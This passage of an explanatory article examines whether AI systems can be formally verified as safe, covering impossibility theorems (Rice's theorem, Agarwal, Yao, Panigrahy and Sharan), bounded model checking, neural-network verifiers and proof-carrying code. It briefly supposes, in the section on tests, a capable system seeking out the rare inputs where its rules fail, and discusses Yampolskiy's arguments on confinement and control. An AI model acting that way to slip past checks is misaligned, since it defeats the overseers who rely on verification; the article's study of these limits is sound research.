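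The proof also concerns predicting harm, which is not always necessary for preventing it. HaltHarm does no harm until it calls HarmHumans, so a mechanism that blocked that call would prevent the harm without predicting anything. Real harm is harder to recognize because it rarely comes as a single labeled operation, but being able to solve the halting problem would not remove that difficulty.

To the objection that engineers verify programs all the time, Alfonseca and colleagues answer that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would have powerful sensors, take the whole world as its input, and run code written in a language that can express every program. The point about language is weak, because engineers wrote seL4, a verified operating-system core, largely in C, which can also express every program if memory is unlimited.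 The point about input is better, because a proof about a program's effects on the world needs assumptions about the world.

In CSER's reply, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden distinguish particular programs from arbitrary ones. They also argue that people could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems worth solving aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose what to compute for reasons. Sevilla and Burden think that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is mostly right. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found the obstruction rare among them, although it is certain for programs written to defeat the checker. But nobody designed the six-state machine Antihydra to be difficult, and whether it halts is an open problem.

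Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use smartphones even though nobody has proved that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that such practical safety extends to superintelligence, but they grant that computability theory can't settle whether it does.

### Agents that can run any program

Keeping an AI from running arbitrary subroutines is harder than it sounds, because people now give language models tools for writing and running code. An agent with an interpreter and unlimited storage is *computationally universal*, meaning it can carry out any computation. The model by itself is more limited. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) cites proofs that some idealized transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are universal, but notes that deployed models are not strictly universal because they have a fixed context window (the amount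 of text they can process at once) and calculate with limited precision.

The proof about HaltHarm gives this rejoinder some support. HaltHarm is a single program, and only its input varies, so even for one particular program there may be no procedure that determines for every input whether the program will do harm.

But verifying a program usually means checking whether it is harmless on *every* input, which is easy to do for HaltHarm. It does harm whenever T halts, so one short example in which T halts proves that it isn't harmless on every input.

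A universal agent can also be easy to verify as safe. Suppose an archive agent runs any program a user sends, in isolation from the archive, then keeps a file if the result is even and copies it if the result is odd. No procedure can determine for every request whether this agent will ever act. Yet the agent never deletes anything, because it can only keep or copy the file, whatever the program returns. Universality makes a specification hard to verify only if compliance depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation.

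A coding agent that can delete files and relies on trained judgment to decide when it should falls between these cases. Its compliance depends on whether that judgment ever fails. Neither Rice's theorem nor the proof about HaltHarm shows whether the agent's judgment will fail, or whether anyone could prove that it won't.

### Finite machines and fast checkers

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state of a particular machine. One can try to extend the impossibility result to finite machines with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem concerns statements about finite structures, such as a network of linked computers, written in a standard formal language called first-order logic. Anyone can check whether such a statement is true of one given structure, but no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all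 finite structures, because their size has no limit. So no single method can confirm every safety property that holds on all possible finite hardware.

A given data center has only one size, though, so nobody needs to certify it for other sizes. Some statements about all sizes can also be proved. As Agarwal points out, people accept a sorting program because they can prove that it correctly orders every admissible list of any finite length.

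Time is a more serious limit. Agarwal defines an alignment objective as a function that gives every AI system a score from 0 to 1, and calls a system aligned if its score is close enough to 1. A checker is "tractable" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal's *semantic barrier* is that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable. This follows from Rice's theorem for systems that can carry out any computation, and from a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues for simpler networks. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No tractable method can solve an NP-complete problem in every case unless P = NP, which has not been proved or disproved.

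*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) obtains a similar result from logical formulas. For any formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build an agent that reads m bits as their values, acts safely if they make the formula true, and acts unsafely otherwise. The agent is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for every combination of values. Deciding this for arbitrary formulas is coNP-complete, so no efficient algorithm exists for this problem either unless P = NP.

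Yao then argues that society will tolerate at most one failure in a billion decisions from a powerful system, and that nobody can feasibly verify such a low rate if the system is sufficiently complex. The theorem doesn't support the second claim. A false formula may fail for only one of the 2^m combinations of its m input bits, so the proof covers only tolerances below 1 in 2^m. One in a billion is below that limit only if m is 29 or less, and an ordinary computer can try all of the roughly 537 million inputs that 29 bits allow. The proof doesn't cover a tolerance of one in a billion for larger systems. With 100 bits, for example, it covers only tolerances below about one in 10³⁰.

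About three billion random trials without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion, if the trials resemble real use. Yao objects that a capable system won't meet its inputs at random, because it will seek out the rare cases in which its rules fail. This is a good reason to want worst-case guarantees, but it doesn't make the theorem apply to a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

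Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) relies on work by Alfonseca and colleagues, Agarwal and Yao. It also adds a newer result about one idealized type of transformer: checking even simple properties of these networks is EXPSPACE-complete, which rules out a tractable method whether or not P equals NP. But Großmann states that such results describe the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

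### What tests can't show

Agarwal's second theorem, the *statistical barrier*, states that a sound and tractable checker can't be complete. The illustration is a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. A checker that tries no input in that range gets the same outputs from both, so it must either approve both, which makes it unsound, or reject both, which makes it incomplete.

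With n tests, some gap between neighboring test points is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a sound checker has to reject all the aligned systems in the lower half of the gap. More tests make the gap smaller, but no finite number of tests eliminates it.

The proof works for checkers that only run the system. But by Agarwal's definition, a checker receives the system and can therefore read its parameters. In the example, a checker that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and very fast. Because reading a program's text can establish properties that no finite number of outputs could, the theorem is too broad as Agarwal states it.

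In Agarwal's experiment, a checker verified part of a small network's behavior. The network has two inputs, 32 hidden units and one output, and the specification requires the output to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The checker uses the network's weights to calculate how low the output could fall anywhere in a given region. It certified regions covering up to 49 percent of the square of permitted inputs. Each region contains infinitely many points, so no series of tests could cover it.

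From 64 percent upward, the checker could no longer reach a verdict, and Agarwal presents this as confirming the theorem. But the checker may have failed because its estimates are deliberately rough. A more exact method would work on a network this small. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line across the square, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. Within each region, the output changes at a constant rate in any direction, so its lowest value is at a corner. A program could check all the corners almost instantly. The network also scored only 95 percent on a grid of test points, so it may break the rule somewhere in the square, in which case withholding a certificate is correct.

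Even if this theorem covers only testing, it is important. Agarwal classifies benchmark scores and red-teaming (having people try to provoke bad behavior) as statistical assurance, which can support a claim about how often a system fails but can't show that it never fails.

### Are safe systems impossible to find?

Yao makes two further claims that would leave little to verify. One is that the networks that are safe with a margin to spare have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all possible weights, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. Yao argues that a change in a safe network's weights can always reduce its safety margin until it is unsafe. But if a network has some margin to spare, every small enough change leaves it safe, so it is surrounded by safe networks that together take up volume.

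For example, suppose a one-unit network takes an input x from 0 to 1 and outputs wx + b, or 0 if that is negative. If any output above 1 is unsafe, the network is safe whenever w and b are both between 0 and 0.4, because its output can't exceed 0.8. These values fill a whole square. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 percent) met a looser standard of safety. This suggests that safe policies are rare among random ones, but training doesn't choose policies at random.

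The other claim relies on a diagonalization argument that fails. For any list of alignment techniques, each of which turns one policy into another, Yao constructs a policy that is supposed to remain unsafe under every technique on the list. But one possible technique replaces every policy with one that never does anything, which is safe. Yao's construction reverses what each technique does to a simple safe policy without showing what the technique would do to the new policy, so it doesn't produce the contradiction that diagonalization needs.

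### A checker that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that three properties of an AI system conflict:

- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- **Trust:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

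An earlier version of the paper called the first property safety and the third artificial general intelligence.

In the simplest case, the system A always gives an answer and has to tell whether a program always halts. The difficult program loops forever if A answers that it halts, and halts otherwise. People who assume that A is accurate can therefore conclude that A won't give that answer and that the program will halt, which solves a problem that A can't. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other behavioral properties, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

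By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, a single such failure means that A lacks human-level reasoning, even if A is better than people at everything else. The people's proof also holds only if their assumption about A is true. A program that asked one of those people instead of A would put that person in the same position. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that A could solve a vast number of other problems, and that a second system could solve this one, although that system would have a difficult program of its own. They say they don't aim to show that human reasoning is superior.

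The theorem limits what A can check, but it doesn't limit what others can establish about A. It assumes that A is accurate, so it would still hold if someone proved this, and people would then have a good reason to trust A.

### Who checks the checker?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued for a broader form of unverifiability. Alfonseca and colleagues report that he concluded in 2012 that nobody should ever let an AI out of confinement. In a later paper on "verifier theory", he argued that every verifier, whether a person or a program, would need its own verifier, and so on without end. His *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* treats control as the central problem of AI safety and divides it according to whether the system is narrow, general, superintelligent or self-improving.

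The regress shows that every verification relies on assumptions, but this is as true of checking a proof of Pythagoras' theorem as it is of checking an AI. In practice, people can stop at a checker that is simple enough to inspect, or compare the results of several. Williams reported that independent mathematicians used several programs to check the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People can check a proof without understanding how an AI found it. The checkers may still share a mistake, or the statement they check may not be the one that matters.

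*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy, cites work ranging from Gödel and Turing to theorems about collective choice. These theorems rule out different things under different assumptions, so their number alone doesn't strengthen the case against verifying any one system.

### Harm that nobody has defined

All the theorems assume the specification is given. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harm is whatever HarmHumans does. Pérez-Acle, who uses the same construction, states that the forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm.

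Yao and Großmann both argue that nobody can supply the missing definition. In what Yao calls the "Enumeration Paradox", people use machine learning because they can't write down every rule that good behavior requires, yet they would need examples covering all those rules to make a learned system safe. Großmann adds that the facts that determine what is harmful may not be available yet. An AI might help a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, and the same knowledge could become dangerous years later if a new pathogen relied on a similar interaction.

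These arguments don't depend on the halting problem, and a faster computer wouldn't resolve them. They are a good reason to distrust any unqualified certificate of safety. But a specification can be useful without matching harm exactly. It can forbid more than necessary, for example by limiting an agent to a short list of approved actions, which Großmann accepts as a target for narrow tasks. The agent will then be unable to do some useful things, and it may still cause harm through actions on the list.

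### One trained model

The theorems and arguments differ in how much they imply about a particular trained model.

| What the argument rules out, where it succeeds | Who makes it | What it implies for one trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A checker that is right about every program | Alfonseca and colleagues | Nothing by itself, since this model may have a proof |
| A checker that is always right and always fast | Agarwal, Yao | General tools may take too long, but this model may have a shortcut |
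| A checker that is always right on open-ended inputs from tests alone | Agarwal, Yao | Passing tests can't prove that it never fails on an untested input |
| A checker for harm in general, without a definition | Yao, Großmann | Nobody can verify it as "safe" until someone states what that means |

Suppose a model reads prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, and someone wants to verify that it never outputs the word DELETE. If the model is deterministic and its output has a maximum length, the question is decidable, because a checker could test each of the finitely many prompts. But there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, so no computer could finish.

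A quicker method would have to use the weights. The hardness theorems don't rule out such a method for this model, because they concern methods that must work for every network, however large. If the rule is only about the output, the engineers can remove DELETE from the vocabulary instead of examining the weights.

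## What changes when running time and size are limited?

When a program's inputs and running time are limited, a checker can decide every question about what the program does within those limits by running it.

A limit on memory has a similar effect, even if the program may run forever. A program with m bits of memory, including the bits that record which line it is on, can be in at most 2^m different states. If it receives no new input, after 2^m steps it must have either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. So if it hasn't deleted anything by then, it never will.

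However, 2^m grows very quickly. With 20 bits, the checker has to run the program for about a million steps. With 64 bits, a computer that takes a billion steps per second would need about 585 years, and a phone has tens of billions of bits. Many programs halt or begin repeating themselves much sooner, and a checker can sometimes find a shortcut by reading the code, but no checker can find one for every program.

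### The budget theorem

Pérez-Acle proves this with another contrary program. Suppose CHECK always determines correctly whether a program deletes anything within its first T steps, where T is the budget. A programmer can then write the following program:

1. Write out the source code of this very program.
2. Run CHECK on that code with budget T.
3. If CHECK approves, DELETE. Otherwise, stop.

If the program carries out line 3 within the budget, CHECK is wrong, because the program makes a deletion exactly when CHECK approves it. A checker that is always right must therefore be so slow that the program runs out of time on line 2. If simulating one step of CHECK takes 10 steps and T is 1,000,000, CHECK must take at least about 100,000 steps on this program. CHECK's running time has to grow in proportion to T. The program stays short, since T takes only a few digits to write. The proof adapts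 the proof of the time hierarchy theorem.

A checker that runs the program for all T steps gets the right answer. After T steps, the program is still on line 2 and hasn't deleted anything, so CHECK correctly approves it. But if the program keeps running, it will eventually finish line 2, receive CHECK's approval, and delete something. The approval therefore protects the archive only if something stops the program after T steps.

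The theorem also means that, in the worst case, checking a program in advance is not much faster than running it in isolation for T steps and blocking any deletion. A checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes abstain or make mistakes. Pérez-Acle examined every member of a family of very small machines to measure how often abstaining leaves safe machines unapproved. A checker that approved only machines containing no forbidden operation never made a mistake. It approved 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

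For programs with m bits of memory, 2^m steps are enough to settle every case. A checker that is always right about such programs needs a number of steps proportional to 2^m on some program whose text is only about m bits long. It also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks, because a program with enough memory to run the checker could do the opposite of what it predicts. So Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that a checker must be simpler than what it checks is wrong for checkers of this kind.

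### Hostile programs and random ones

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, using eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the whole budget was always right. The other seven were faster, and each was wrong at every budget. One ran the program for half the budget, another searched the program's text for the forbidden operation, and a third approved every program.

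Random programs were much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, each with 4 to 24 instructions, and found that 1.6 percent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2 percent of those with 24. For unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

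These rates apply only to random sequences of instructions, which usually do something forbidden early or not at all. Programs that people write for a purpose can run much longer before doing something forbidden. A backup program that deletes old files after thirty days will pass any test for deletions that covers only its first week. Pérez-Acle also found that a test of any fixed length misses some violations once programs are long enough.

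Longer tests don't remove every kind of error either. For the confidentiality rule, Pérez-Acle's test ran each program for a fixed number of steps with each value of the secret bit, then compared what it had published. At every test length from 64 steps up, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of compliant programs, depending on program length. In the cases Pérez-Acle examined, the program published the same endless sequence for both values but faster for one, so one list was longer whenever the test stopped.

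### Bounded model checking

A checker can look for a violation within k steps without trying every possible sequence of inputs. In *bounded model checking*, it writes the search as a logical formula and gives the formula to a general-purpose program called a solver.

Suppose an archive agent has a counter s that runs from 0 to 7. At each step it receives a request x, which is 0 or 1, and adds 2x to the counter. The counter wraps around, so 6 + 2 gives 0 and 7 + 2 gives 1. The agent deletes the archive if s ever reaches 7. The programmer meant to start the counter at 0 but started it at 1 by mistake. To check the first two steps, we do the following:

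1. **Unroll the program.** We give the counter a separate name at each moment, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and call the two requests x₀ and x₁.
2. **Write the formula.** It has three parts, which must all be true together:
   - the start: s₀ = 1;
   - the steps: s₁ = s₀ + 2x₀ and s₂ = s₁ + 2x₁, with wrapping;
   - the violation: s₀ = 7 or s₁ = 7 or s₂ = 7.
3. **Search.** The solver looks for values that make the formula true.

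The solver finds no solution for two steps, because the counter can get no further than 5 in that time. The agent is therefore safe for two steps. If we unroll a third step, the solver finds a solution in which all three requests are 1 and the counter goes from 1 to 3, 5 and 7. This solution is a certificate of the violation, since anyone can feed the agent those three requests and see it delete the archive.

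Many solvers work only with variables that are true or false, so each value of the counter becomes three bits and the addition becomes a set of logical rules. The most successful method is *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). The solver picks a value for one variable and works out what follows from it. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of choices that caused it and never tries that combination again. This often rules out a huge number of cases at once, although some formulas still take far too long.

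### From k steps to every step

Suppose the programmer corrects the mistake so that the counter starts at 0. The solver now finds no violation within three steps. Checking seven steps would show whether the counter can ever reach 7, because it has only eight values and a shortest path to 7 repeats none of them. But for a program with m bits of memory, the check may have to cover almost 2^m steps.

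*Induction* can avoid this. To prove that a property always holds, we show that it holds at the start and that, if it holds at one step, it also holds at the next. The solver only has to check a single step, however long the agent runs.

We might first try the property "s is not 7". It holds at the start, but the second part of the proof fails because the solver finds that if s is 5 and the request is 1, the next value is 7. This isn't a real violation, because a counter that starts at 0 never reaches 5. The solver still considers that case because "s is not 7" doesn't rule it out.

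The property "s is even" proves that the agent never deletes the archive. The counter s starts at 0, which is even. Adding 0 or 2 keeps it even, and so does wrapping around from 6 to 0. The counter therefore never reaches 7, the value at which the agent would delete the archive. The property is a certificate, because anyone can check these facts without finding the proof again.

A person or program has to find a property like "s is even", which is often the hard part. A method called *k-induction* sometimes avoids this by looking at several steps at once. If we ignore steps on which the counter stays the same, it can reach 7 only from 5, 5 only from 3, 3 only from 1, and 1 only from 7. So no series of four different values other than 7 can lead to 7. Any violation would therefore have to happen within the first three steps, and the solver has already ruled that out.

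### Verifying a neural network

Many neural networks process each input in a fixed number of steps, so there is nothing to unroll. What makes them hard to verify is the number of possible inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem as follows. Given a network f, a region X of inputs and a property ψ of outputs, determine whether

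ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in X.

The most widely studied property is *local robustness*, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. For example, X might contain every image that differs from a photograph of a stop sign by at most a small amount at each pixel, and ψ might require the network to classify each of these images as a stop sign.

A very small network shows how a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs. It has one input x, between 0 and 1, two hidden units and an output y:

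- h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

*ReLU* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose the archive agent deletes a file if y is above 1.5, so we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. *Interval bound propagation* works out the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could have:

1. Since x is between 0 and 1, 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1.
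2. In 1 − 2x, the highest x gives the lowest result, but the range is again −1 to 1.
3. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1.
4. Their sum y is therefore between 0 and 2.

This doesn't prove the property, because 2 is above 1.5. It doesn't show a violation either, because the calculation assumes that h₁ and h₂ could both be 1, but h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ is 1 only when x is 0.

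The verifier can now *branch* by splitting the region in two and repeating the calculation for each half. If x is between 0 and 0.5, then 2x − 1 is never positive, so h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between 0.5 and 1, then h₂ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole region, so the agent never deletes a file.

The first calculation is sound but incomplete. For ReLU networks, a verifier can make the method complete by branching on whether each hidden unit is on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network's output is a linear function of its input. But n undecided units can lead to as many as 2^n cases.

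Better bounds reduce the need for branching. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of adding x₁ + x₂ to x₁ − x₂, where both inputs are between −1 and 1. The sum is 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4 because they treat the two expressions as unrelated. The CROWN method tracks how each bound depends on the original inputs, so it finds the exact range. The gap between the two methods grows quickly with network depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for part of the calculation, the final bounds shifted by up to about 6 in networks with four layers and by almost 800 in one with six.

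### NP-completeness and a refuted hypothesis

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof shows that a network can encode any instance of *3-SAT*, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. One condition might be "a is true, b is false, or c is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the hidden unit ReLU(b − a − c) is 0 when this condition holds and 1 when it doesn't. The sum of such units, one for each condition, is 0 only when all the conditions hold.

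Inputs such as 0.5 are neither true nor false, so the network also has to detect them. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive for anything in between. If this expression is 0 for every variable and the sum of the conditions is also 0, the input is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that could always find such an input, or prove that there is none, could therefore solve 3-SAT. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of 100 test problems that use this kind of encoding. Because the designers know which formulas have solutions, they can catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

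NP-completeness does not prove that a complete verifier must take exponential time in the worst case, although Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude this from the 2017 result. Even if P and NP are different, there could be methods that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. Researchers used to rule out such methods by also assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which stated that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems with n variables. Since the encoding needs only one network input per variable, ETH would have implied that verification time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

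The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which an internal Claude model found without human input. Both have computer-checked proofs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. A stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, is also false.

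Claims about verification that assumed ETH or SETH have therefore lost their support, but Fortnow points out that this doesn't make them false. The new algorithm also doesn't automatically speed up other NP-complete problems. Translating the traveling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for example, adds so many variables that the advantage disappears. Translating a neural network is likely to add too many variables as well, since the formula has to describe all the network's arithmetic.

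The algorithm is no help in practice, even for 3-SAT. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL).

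The other hardness results still stand, including the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks and the results of Agarwal and Yao that assume P ≠ NP. Whether P and NP differ was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The budget theorem also stands, because its proof doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis about how hard a problem is.

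### What verifiers can do now

The yearly VNN-COMP contest gives some idea of how verifiers perform on the networks people want to check, which worst-case results don't show. It has grown from 16 main sets of problems in 2025 to 24 sets in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. A wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a correct one earns.

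The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A deliberately simple verifier, which looks for violations and then calculates bounds without branching, solved 1,551, so almost half of the problems didn't need the more advanced methods.

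One set of problems concerns ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. When researchers first verified these networks, individual problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The contest allows less than two minutes for each problem.

Networks that classify images are harder to verify, even when researchers train them to make verification easier. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network classified 83.5 percent of small test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved for 66 percent of all the images that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if every color value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. It ran out of time on 6.6 percent.

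A network that controls a machine acts repeatedly, so the verifier again has to cover every step. Some of the contest's problems are set up so that induction covers them all. They combine a controller, a model of the machine and a network that marks out a set of safe states. The verifier has to prove that every state in the set obeys the safety rule and that the controller never takes the machine out of the set. This is the same kind of proof as the one that used "s is even" for the counter. But the machines have only two to six state variables, and the combined networks have a few thousand parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

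Many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their proofs, but computers round numbers, so a network that has been proven safe could still break the rule when it runs if its output is very close to the threshold. The contest also doesn't require certificates that would let others check the proofs, although the contest for ordinary software does in many categories. If a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, the organizers may notice only if another verifier finds a violation or they already know the answer. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

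### Transformers and frontier models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks. A ReLU network multiplies its values only by fixed weights, but a transformer's attention mechanism also multiplies together values that depend on the input. It then applies *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each of these weights depends on all the scores, so treating the weights separately gives very loose bounds. Researchers are working on tighter bounds, for example in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead relates transformers to simpler kinds of machines that researchers understand better.

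The contest's main transformer problems use two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them small, with two or three layers, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60 percent of their test images correctly. Even for networks this small, the property to prove is only that changing each color value by 1 part in 255 doesn't change the answer.

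The contest also includes problems about language, such as whether a chatbot recognizes that a user is asking if it is human. The verifier checks only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that reads 30 numbers per sentence, not the language model that turns each sentence into numbers. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the points that represent them. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that don't correspond to any sentence, but not rewordings that fall outside it.

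The largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. Developers generally don't publish the sizes of the leading models.

Memory is one obstacle to closing this gap. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with a single very wide hidden layer, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. The calculation needed almost 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or about half that on each of two. Dividing the weights among more processors saves only a limited amount of memory, because during branching the verifier uses most of its memory to store other data for each hidden unit.

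Long answers make a language model harder to verify, because each new token depends on the model's earlier output. To verify a 500-token answer directly, a checker would have to unroll the model into 500 copies of the whole network, one for each token.

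## Can a system be built so that its behavior is provable?

A large language model is hard to verify partly because nobody designed it to be verified. Verification is easier when engineers can choose what to build. They can use a checker that accepts only programs submitted with evidence of their safety. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns checkers that have to judge every program correctly, and this one is allowed to reject some safe programs. When that happens, the programmer can try to rewrite the program in a form that is easier to prove safe.

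### Proof-carrying code

Some operating systems let users install their own code in the kernel, the core that controls the machine. An error there can corrupt the whole system, but checking every action while the code runs makes it slow. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that users attach a proof of safety to their code. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) worked out the theory in more detail.

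In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process, and each entry consists of a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag isn't 0, and it may not touch any other entry. Suppose a user wants to install this program:

1. Read the tag.
2. If the tag is 0, go to line 5.
3. Read the data word and add 1.
4. Write the result to the data word.
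5. Return.

The kernel and the user then go through four stages:

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It sets out what each kind of instruction requires, which rules of logic a proof may use, and a *precondition*, which is what the kernel guarantees when it starts the user's code. Here the precondition is that the tag and the data word are readable and that, if the tag isn't 0, the data word is writable.
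2. The user's software works backward through the program and collects what each line requires. Line 5 requires nothing, line 4 requires the data word to be writable, and line 3 requires it to be readable. Because of line 2, these requirements apply only if the tag isn't 0. Line 1 requires the tag to be readable. The result is a single logical statement: the tag is readable and, if it isn't 0, the data word is readable and writable.
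3. The user proves that the precondition implies this statement and attaches the proof to the code. In this case each part follows directly.
4. The kernel works out the statement again from the code it has received, and checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the kernel can run the code at full speed, as often as needed, with no further checks.

If the user removes line 2 to save time, the statement requires the data word to be writable whatever the tag is. The precondition doesn't imply that, so no valid proof exists. If someone tampers with the code after the user has finished the proof, the kernel derives a new statement from the altered code, and the old proof will fit it only if the altered program also obeys the policy.

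Necula and Lee applied the method to packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. The filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent ones for the Berkeley Packet Filter, a standard system that interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses at run time. The kernel has to trust only its policy and its proof checker, not the user or the software that found the proof. Necula estimates that a simple version of the checker's core takes a couple of pages of code.

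The packet filters contained no loops. If a program has loops, the user also has to supply an invariant for each loop, a property like "s is even" that every round preserves. Necula considers finding invariants the main difficulty in producing proofs. But the user can change the program to make the proof easier, for example by inserting a test before each access to a list. This isn't possible when a program has to be checked exactly as it is.

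### A checker in the Linux kernel

eBPF, the successor to the Berkeley Packet Filter, lets people install small programs in the Linux kernel. These programs don't carry proofs, so a verifier inside the kernel tries to prove each one safe by following the paths the program could take and tracking, among other things, the range of values each variable could have. Pérez-Acle cites the verifier as a deployed example of a gatekeeper that admits only programs it can prove safe and therefore rejects some safe ones.

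Suppose a table has slots 0 to 7 and x is an unknown number from 0 to 7. A program calculates x + 5, subtracts x, and reads the slot with the resulting number. It always reads slot 5. But a verifier that tracks only ranges calculates that x + 5 is between 5 and 12, and that the result after subtracting x is between −2 and 12. Because that range includes numbers outside the table, the verifier has to reject the program. The programmer can get the program accepted by adding a line that stops it if the slot number is below 0 or above 7. That line never has any effect, but it lets the verifier prove that the program reads only slots in the table.

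The kernel's users have to trust the whole verifier, which is far larger than Necula's proof checker. Security researchers have found mistakes in the verifier's range calculations that let unsafe programs through.

### What an admission list has to contain

Pérez-Acle describes what such gatekeepers can achieve in general. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the set it does admit. It does its job if

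O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that A contains everything in O and nothing unsafe. Which other safe programs it contains doesn't matter. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this job exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If it may keep a program waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. Programs with valid proofs form a confirmable set, because anyone can search through all possible proofs, but a gatekeeper that checks only the proof attached to a program always finishes.

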